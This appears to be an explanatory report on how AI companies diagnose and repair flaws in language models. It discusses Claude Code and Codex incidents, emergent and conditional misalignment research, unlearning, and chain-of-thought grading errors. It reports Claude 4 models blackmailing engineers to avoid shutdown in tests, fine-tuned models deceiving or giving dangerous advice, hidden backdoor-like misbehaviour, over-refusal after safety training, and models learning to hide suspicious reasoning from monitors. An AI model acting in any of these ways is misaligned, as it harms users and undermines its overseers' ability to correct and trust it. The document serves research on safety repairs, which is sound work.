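The third cause was the system-prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop, and they removed the instruction immediately. Anthropic has not said how many runs this result came from, and a drop of about that size is within the single-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

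Ablation works well for this kind of fault. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and when harm requires two lines together, removing either one eliminates it. Ablation can miss faults where either line alone would cause the same harm, because the score stays low when only one is removed.

#### Evidence from outside the company

Customers had some evidence that Anthropic's engineers could not freely collect. A user named Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her own group's Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude had shifted from reading files before acting to editing first, which was faster but riskier. LeadDev reported the analysis and criticised Anthropic for staying largely silent through weeks of complaints. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented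 the causes.

A customer can use an analysis like this to establish that behaviour changed, and roughly when, without access to anyone else's conversations. But they can't easily separate causes that overlap in time, because they don't know what the company changed. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

#### A newer model finds the bug

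After fixing the idle-session bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the code changes that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers supplied the other code repositories needed to understand the changes, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The result is encouraging because the bug came from an interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's reasoning feature, and a reviewer who sees only one of those parts is unlikely to notice it. But the trial covered a single bug, and the engineers already knew which changes were faulty and which repositories mattered. Anthropic has also not reported how many harmless changes the same reviewer would flag, and too many false alarms would waste the time it is meant to save. A stronger trial would run the reviewer on hundreds of ordinary changes, with the known bugs mixed in.

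Anthropic is changing the reviewer to support extra repositories. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. After a waiting period, it will gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

Some of these promises resemble those of September 2025, and the evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, though the company didn't necessarily ignore its earlier lessons. In April it could immediately confirm that the API and servers were unaffected, which would have been difficult the previous August. The better monitoring may have helped. But testing the live API can't reveal a fault in a separate program that deletes part of the conversation before sending the rest to the API.

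### A fault that outlasted the investigation

Engineers can also end a search before they have found every cause. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming assistant, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. The team thought that several smaller faults had combined with shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

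One fault remained. According to Fitch, an outside developer, a security measure in the version released on 1 October removed settings that tell programs where to find shared code. Programs that Codex launched often used another copy of the code and ran far more slowly, instead of failing with an error. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI's engineers merged a fix the next day.

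By Fitch's own timeline, users had the fault for 99 days before anyone told OpenAI the cause, and writing and accepting the fix then took one day. A case like this is memorable partly because the fix was so quick. "Several small causes" is an awkward result for any investigation because, although it was true of both Anthropic incidents, a team that had missed something would reach the same conclusion.

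### Two studies of incidents at Microsoft

Published postmortems are a biased sample, since companies tend to write them about failures that were public and interesting. Two groups of researchers have studied incidents more systematically, both using Microsoft's internal records. Chen and colleagues studied generative AI cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers a platform that runs trained models for customers.

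| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Sample | Hundreds of thousands of incidents for general patterns, and an undisclosed number of serious ones for causes and remedies | 156 serious incidents |
| Causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1%, operator error 12.7% | Software that runs the model 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
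| Found by automatic monitors | 61.7% | 74% |
| Remedies | Improvised fix 22.4%, recovered unaided 19.7%, rollback 15.2%, configuration fix 13.0%, infrastructure fix 12.1%, fix by customers or partners 10.0%, code fix 7.6% | No action or monitoring only 48.1%, hotfix 28.2%, added capacity 9.6%, restart 9.0%, rerouted traffic 4.5%, deleted deployment 0.6% |
| Time to mitigate | 1.12 time units on average, against 0.65 for other cloud services | A quarter took longer than about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May |

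Both groups sorted incident records by hand. In Chen's study, two researchers labelled the serious incidents independently and reached agreement scores of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Ranganathan and colleagues had five engineers label the incidents using a written rulebook, then relabelled 31 of them and got the same answer about 90% of the time. The labels are therefore consistent, but both groups recorded only one main cause per incident, which hides cases where several faults combined.

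Chen and colleagues cross-tabulated symptoms and causes and found, as the Grok incident suggested, that one symptom could have several causes. An unexpected output, for example, might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's mistake. If a worn-out GPU makes a model write gibberish, an engineer who suspects the weights will look in the wrong place.

People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The generative AI monitors also raised false alarms 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% elsewhere, and chasing false alarms leaves engineers less time for real faults. The first team to receive an incident had to pass it on 14.3% of the time when a person reported it, and 9.3% of the time when a monitor did.

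Incidents that monitors caught also took less time to mitigate. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the troubleshooting guides that many alerts link to. But monitors probably also tend to catch simpler faults, such as an expired password, which an engineer can fix quickly however they are reported. The data can't separate these explanations.

Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents. The gap held for every type of remedy, so slower remedies alone don't explain it. It may still have more to do with the immaturity of the services and their monitoring than with anything about the models. Almost half of the AI services were in development or preview, and their monitors were often adapted from tools built for other software. Microsoft also withheld the length of its time unit, so outsiders can't convert the averages into hours.

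Ranganathan and colleagues do report times in hours, counted from the start of the problem. They attribute the rise from 32 to 49 hours to manual work, and say that hotfixes (urgent changes to code or settings) took longest because engineers had to validate them. Rerouting traffic and restarting machines were faster. They have no category for rollback, and some of their hotfixes may have been reversals of a recent change, so their figures neither support nor contradict the 15.2% in the earlier study. The published figures cover the whole time to mitigation, so they don't show how much of the 49 hours was spent finding the cause.

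The higher share of incidents that monitors caught in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring had improved. The later study covers one platform and only serious incidents, most of which involved servers returning errors. Software can count those errors much more easily than it can recognise a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Searching for a safety flaw

These incidents are mostly failures of quality and reliability. In Chen's study, the category closest to safety was malfunctioning filters, which made up a small share of incidents. In the later study, it was invalid outputs caused by wrong settings, about five of the 156 incidents. The cases show how engineers search for causes, but their durations don't measure how long safety repairs take.

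A safety flaw might get a faster response than these incidents did. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took longest to mitigate because teams left them unresolved for long periods. A company would presumably give dangerous output a higher priority than a chatbot that repeats itself.

The search itself is likely to be harder, though. Both of Anthropic's investigations depended on customers complaining. Someone who gets working instructions for a crime has no reason to complain, and the ChatGPT update showed that people may like harmful flattery. Serious failures may also be rare. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations of a certain kind, a tester needs about 30,000 such conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to learn whether a particular change caused it.

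Investigators who can read the records may still miss an incident. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to search transcripts of its own tests for cases in which Claude had internet access. The search missed a whole set of transcripts. Staff found them in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered an incident from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These came from testing and training, so the privacy rules that slowed the 2025 investigation presumably did not apply, yet the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

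## Why does correcting one behaviour disturb others?

A flaw in a model's weights is harder to isolate than a bad line in a system prompt, which a developer can delete without changing the rest. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so engineers need extra time to build the fix and check what else it has changed.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

Training reduces a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on some task. The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increased, so training software improves the model by moving the weights a small step against the gradient. If the gradients for two tasks are *g*A and *g*B, a step of size η that reduces loss A changes loss B by about −η(*g*A·*g*B), where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

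As an illustration, take a model with only two weights, in which *g*A is (2, 1), *g*B is (−1, 1) and η is 0.1. Loss A changes by −0.1 × (2×2 + 1×1), a fall of 0.5. Loss B changes by −0.1 × (2×(−1) + 1×1), a rise of 0.1. If A measures dangerous medical advice and B measures pointless refusals, the repair has worked, but refusals have become slightly more common even though no training example mentioned them. (With a positive dot product, B would have improved too, so entanglement sometimes helps.)

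Engineers who know about B can avoid the damage. Stepping along (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1) leaves B unchanged and lowers A by 0.45, slightly less than the original step would. But they can do this only for behaviours they measure, and nobody has a complete list of a chat model's behaviours. The formula is also accurate only for small steps. The gradients change as the weights move, so after thousands of steps engineers can find out what happened to B only by testing it.

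### When reward signals compete

Reinforcement learning is another source of trouble because it usually combines several reward signals into one score. Suppose one signal measures accuracy and another measures users' approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on accuracy alone, but with equal weights it gets 0.70 and the flattering answer gets 0.75. Adding the approval signal therefore makes training favour flattery, even though the accuracy signal hasn't changed.

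The preference flips once approval counts for more than four ninths (about 44%) of the total. OpenAI suspected that something similar happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Cutting approval to 40% would put the honest answer ahead again, by 0.76 to 0.72. But the new weighting would also apply to every other reply, including those where users' approval was the only signal that penalised a rude or confusing answer. An engineer who reduces the weight in a hurry has to check those replies too.

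### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Experiments that deliberately make a model worse provide striking evidence of entanglement. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

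Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They also got it from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a score and contains far less information than a written example, so they suspected the training was strengthening something the model already had.

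To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into often interpretable parts. One part was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the damaged models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them bad, and that strengthening a bad character is an easy way to fit bad examples. The character then appears in other conversations. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

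Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

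The two newest models in that comparison changed least, which might mean developers are getting better at preventing the problem. However, the training method modified only some of the components in Qwen3.8-27B, so that model may have been harder to change. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception, which increased in every model.

The experiments matter for repair because a hurried fix can include bad examples by accident, even though no developer would repair a chatbot by deliberately teaching it to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in training data and saw broad misbehaviour when a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it took three quarters. Checking a few thousand examples before training takes time, but it is quicker than finding out afterwards what the model learned from them.

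Stopping training early also helps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misbehaviour usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. The last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. A developer could use the same method in a repair, but would have to test several copies instead of one, with tests that can detect the side effect. Standard questions can miss it. After insecure-code training, Domingues and colleagues' eight models averaged zero on the eight standard questions, although their discriminatory answers had risen by 0.18 on the study's scale.

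### Refusing too much

Safety training can cause the opposite problem, making a model refuse harmless requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added examples of safe replies to the data used to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA models. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. Adding too many made them refuse safe requests that resembled dangerous ones. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program resembles one about how to kill a person.

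These were small models by current standards, and developers have known about the problem for years, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. The problem is still an obvious risk when a company is reacting to a scandal, because the quickest dataset to assemble is one of dangerous requests paired with refusals. An easy precaution is to add harmless requests with similar wording and test on a separate set of them.

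### What a new version breaks

Companies often release a safety fix in the next regular version of a model, along with many other changes. The new version may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. If a model used to answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and now answers 760, it may have gained 60 correct answers and lost none, or gained 110 and lost 50, with the same average score either way.

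Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these losses "negative flips" and counted them in five updates to small open models. All five updates raised average accuracy. In one example, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

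A newer model can be much worse at a particular job that people rely on it for. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how relevant passages were to search queries. With a simple prompt on one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a more structured prompt, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than its predecessor, but misgraded 5.7% of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly.

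Updating a model is especially likely to change behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) finds that performance fell in 22.9% of the cases tested after updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3. Falls of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. After one GPT-4o update in 2024, the model was 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim.

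These updates changed far more than a targeted safety fix would, so the figures probably overstate the side effects of a small correction. The figures are more relevant when a fix has to wait for a full release. The developer then has to validate the whole release, and a regression in programming ability can delay a correction to medical advice.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update would break, but found none that worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. This approach is also a problem for safety repairs, because the old version still has the flaw.

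### Can engineers change only the faulty part?

Model editing is the most direct attempt at a narrow repair. It treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table, in which one pattern of internal activity (the key) goes in and another (the value) comes out. An edit usually takes four steps:

1. Disrupt different layers in turn to find the one that most affects the unwanted answer.
2. Record the key that the prompt produces at that layer.
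3. Calculate a value that would lead to the desired answer.
4. Make the smallest change to the layer's weights that connects the old key to the new value.

An edit meant for one prompt also affects other prompts that produce similar keys. In the simplest form of the method, a prompt with key *k*₂ receives a fraction (*k*·*k*₂)/(*k*·*k*) of the change intended for key *k*. If *k* is (1, 0), a prompt with the key (0, 1) receives none of the change, but an unrelated prompt with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of it. Practical methods adjust the calculation to protect common inputs, which reduces the spillover but doesn't eliminate it. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that even one edit could make a model collapse on unrelated tasks.

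Editing also suits some flaws better than others. If a model gives the wrong maximum dose for one drug, an engineer can specify the prompt and the correct answer. But a model can flatter users in response to almost any prompt, so there is no single prompt and answer to edit.

Unlearning tries to remove a whole topic or ability from a model. The developer collects a "forget set" of things the model should stop producing and a "retain set" of things it should keep doing. Training then makes the responses in the forget set less likely, or scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes them. Meanwhile, ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage to other abilities. Testers then check the model on both sets and try to bring the removed ability back.

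Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, used unlearning to make two small models stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals also fell in untargeted areas, such as bias, and fell further when the target was safety. They fell most in the untargeted areas that the models represented most similarly to the target in their early layers, much as the calculation for editing would predict. Training on a small retain set of examples from the affected areas largely restored the refusals, but the researchers had to measure the damage first to choose those examples.

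Removed abilities can also return. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that a leading unlearning method had apparently removed. This is most worrying for models whose weights anyone can download. But a company that keeps its weights private also retrains its models repeatedly, and would be wise to check for removed abilities after each round.

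#### Holding the rest of the model still

Another approach is to train the flaw away while penalising any other change to the model. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the old model's. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning taught a model its task almost perfectly but left it giving misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. The strongest KL penalty cut that to 3.6%, but task accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points. A more targeted penalty, aimed at drift towards the unwanted trait, cut the misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

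The targeted penalty is clearly the better option if it is reliable, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier penalties of a similar kind that failed because the model learned to represent the same trait in other ways. A stricter method that blocked the relevant directions completely, though, kept working through a second pass over the data. A team also has to diagnose which trait to penalise before it can use the penalty.

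Steering adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights, which makes it attractive in an emergency. However, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports only a partial repair. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty reduced the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The steered model also scored higher on a separate honesty test than the original had before fine-tuning, so a team that ran only that test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

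### Repairs that hide the flaw

The obvious way to correct bad training is to follow it with good training, and at first this looked easy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had made misaligned with insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although on a wider set of tests some misbehaviour remained above its original level.

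The speed of this recovery may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to remove the problem almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, they no longer saw the quick recovery and could instead misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem. They also started with GPT-4o trained on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. The researchers then added an instruction to format the reply as a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure code used in training. With this instruction, 0.41% of replies to the same questions were misaligned, ten times the rate without it,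 while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies.

The 0.41% rate is still a large improvement on the unrepaired model, but the remaining misalignment is hard to find. A tester would first have to think of asking for Python formatting, and would then need about 730 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. An engineer could design such a test in minutes if they knew what the bad data looked like, but they would not know this if they had skipped the diagnosis to save time.

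Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid the flaw even better. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of questions in the coding format. In another test, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

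Inoculation prompting has a related weakness. In this technique, developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as its default. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that otherwise led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of replies to a specially formatted question. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models never or almost never did so. When the training instruction was the system prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs, and in other experiments the effect was weaker with on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own replies. Even so, the results give developers a reason to retest a repaired model whenever someone edits its system prompt, and such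 an edit is usually the fastest fix.

### Alignment training that transfers well

Entanglement can also help developers, if a lesson about one situation improves behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional tests. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared it to act on its own with software tools.

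Researchers first tried to correct the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation. They then changed the data and measured misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
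| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, even though the user has the dilemma in this data and the assistant only talks about it. It also did better on a broader automated audit, on which the test-like data had brought little benefit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

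Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when combined with stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in another their benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents, models and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer can't assume another company's successful repair will work if copied.

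A company may not be able to reuse a fix across its own models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A company that serves several models with the same flaw would therefore have to validate the fix on each of them.

Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because the researchers had tried many datasets and kept the best. That search took time, and the first model to get the full benefit of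 the new methods, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, six months after Claude 4.

Whether an urgent fix should train directly against a flaw depends largely on how narrow the flaw is. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sensible for something like a single jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, but advise against it for a broad failing such as willingness to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly against blackmail and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The training also made the blackmail test much less useful as a warning sign, so a company that trains this way needs other tests that it has kept out of training.

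## Why is retraining slow, and how do flaws survive it?

Training directly against a single flaw has a practical advantage over deeper methods, because a developer can do it last. Each stage of post-training starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so correcting an early stage means repeating every later one.

### A chain of training stages

A common order is supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, then evaluation. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two replies, and the model learns to write more like the winners. Developers often also make smaller, cheaper models by training them on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. Those models come at the end of the chain:

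SFT → preference training → reinforcement learning → evaluation → smaller models

Suppose, for illustration, that the first four stages take 2, 3, 10 and 5 days. How long a correction takes then depends heavily on the stage at which it is made.

| Where the correction goes in | What the team has to run | Days until it has a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | All four stages | 20 |
| Preference training | Preference training, reinforcement learning and evaluation | 18 |
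| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and evaluation | 15 |
| A new one-day corrective stage at the end | The corrective stage and evaluation | 6 |

An engineer who replaces a few bad SFT examples can't simply reuse the results of the later training stages. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it writes itself, so a model that started from different examples writes different replies, gets different scores and ends up with different weights. Engineers could try adding the weight changes from the old run to the new starting point, but those changes came from training a different model, and only testing would show whether they still worked.

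More chips can speed up the work within a stage, but the stages still have to run in order. So do the rounds within reinforcement learning, because each round is supposed to use replies from the latest weights. Even if the team could finish the SFT stage instantly, a correction there would still take 18 days.

A failed evaluation also adds more time when the correction is early. If one attempt in three fails and each failure means restarting from the corrected stage, a repair takes 1.5 attempts on average, or 30 days for a correction in SFT and nine days for one at the end.

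Customers who use a smaller model wait longer. If distillation takes four days and testing the small model takes three, they get the fix after 27 or 13 days. The team could add a corrective stage directly to the small model in one day, plus three for testing, but would then have to maintain two separate fixes. Correcting the pretraining data would come before all of these steps and add weeks or months.

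When users are exposed to dangerous behaviour, most teams would reasonably choose the six-day fix. But it leaves the bad examples in the SFT data. The next model trained on that data can learn the same flaw, and so can any model trained on text that the flawed model wrote before it was corrected. The team still has to fix the data after the emergency, when other work is competing for its time.

The next model may also be in training already. Suppose the team finds the bad examples at the end of day 12 of that model's schedule, with three days of reinforcement learning left. Finishing the run, adding a one-day correction and evaluating the result takes nine more days, while restarting from SFT takes 20. Restarting would delay every other improvement in the new model by 11 days and waste most of the compute already used for its post-training. Unless the flaw is serious, a company will probably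 finish the run and patch the result.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A harmless flaw in OpenAI's models shows how a habit can pass from one model to the next. Over several generations, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for one optional feature.

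OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had dropped, and nothing pointed to a particular change in training. The increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them further for a few months.

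Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which made some whimsy likely but did not explain why the mentions had increased from one model to the next.

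OpenAI's engineers then used Codex to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. One reward signal stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had designed the signal to encourage the Nerdy personality and had not meant it to reward those words.

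The engineers also tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it as with it. Entanglement makes this kind of spillover between behaviours likely.

The habit also spread because OpenAI trains models partly on replies that earlier models wrote, and some of those replies contained goblins. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that had become tics in the same way. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes the tic more common, engineers reuse the resulting text for SFT, and the next model produces the tic even more readily.

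Removing the reward may not be enough to eliminate a habit, and engineers may also have to clean the text they reuse for training. Suppose each new model picks up 80% of its predecessor's habit from reused text, and the reward then doubles what it picked up. The habit grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation. If engineers remove the reward but keep reusing the text, the habit shrinks by only a fifth per generation, and about half of it remains after three generations.

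OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt to suppress them as a stopgap. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back, so the habit was evidently still in the weights.

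The concentration of mentions, the scores and the growth during training are good evidence that the Nerdy reward was the original source. The evidence is weaker on how much the reward and the reused text each contributed, because OpenAI has not reported an experiment that trains the same model without one or the other.

About five months passed between the first clear sign and the published explanation. That is a poor guide to how long a dangerous flaw would last, since OpenAI had little reason to hurry to fix the goblin problem. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could correct the reward and the data for later models as part of its normal work, but it was too late for those corrections to help GPT-5.5.

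Goblins are also unusually easy to trace, because an engineer can count them with a word search and delete the examples that contain them. Even so, most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example with that word would have thrown away good data. Most safety flaws have no telltale word. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, someone would have to judge each reused answer on its content, and a filter based on another model's judgement would miss some of the overconfident answers.

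### When graders could read the model's reasoning

A training error can also pass from model to model without causing any odd behaviour that would reveal it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The search is only useful if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. In reinforcement learning, other models called graders often score the replies. If a grader can see the reasoning and penalises anything suspicious, the trained model may learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning but still act on them. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from graders.

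In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen it. The company had built a system to detect this mistake automatically and then found cases by scanning earlier training runs. The models affected included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. (A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task.)

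Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases:

- A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a statement quoted by a commenter on the post, it was limited to tasks that involve operating a computer, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.
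- A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.

Anthropic noticed the small error in Opus 4.6 and reported it, but the larger one went undetected for longer and reached another model. Redwood Research argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its process. Redwood does not report how Anthropic found the larger error, or any retraining to correct it.

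Outsiders could not spot either company's problem. In the same post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its own models' reasoning free of this pressure, before OpenAI disclosed its problem.

#### How hard was the error to find?

Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could accidentally expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If the guess is right, this is a good example of a pipeline jungle, and finding a fault in it would mean searching through every team's work.

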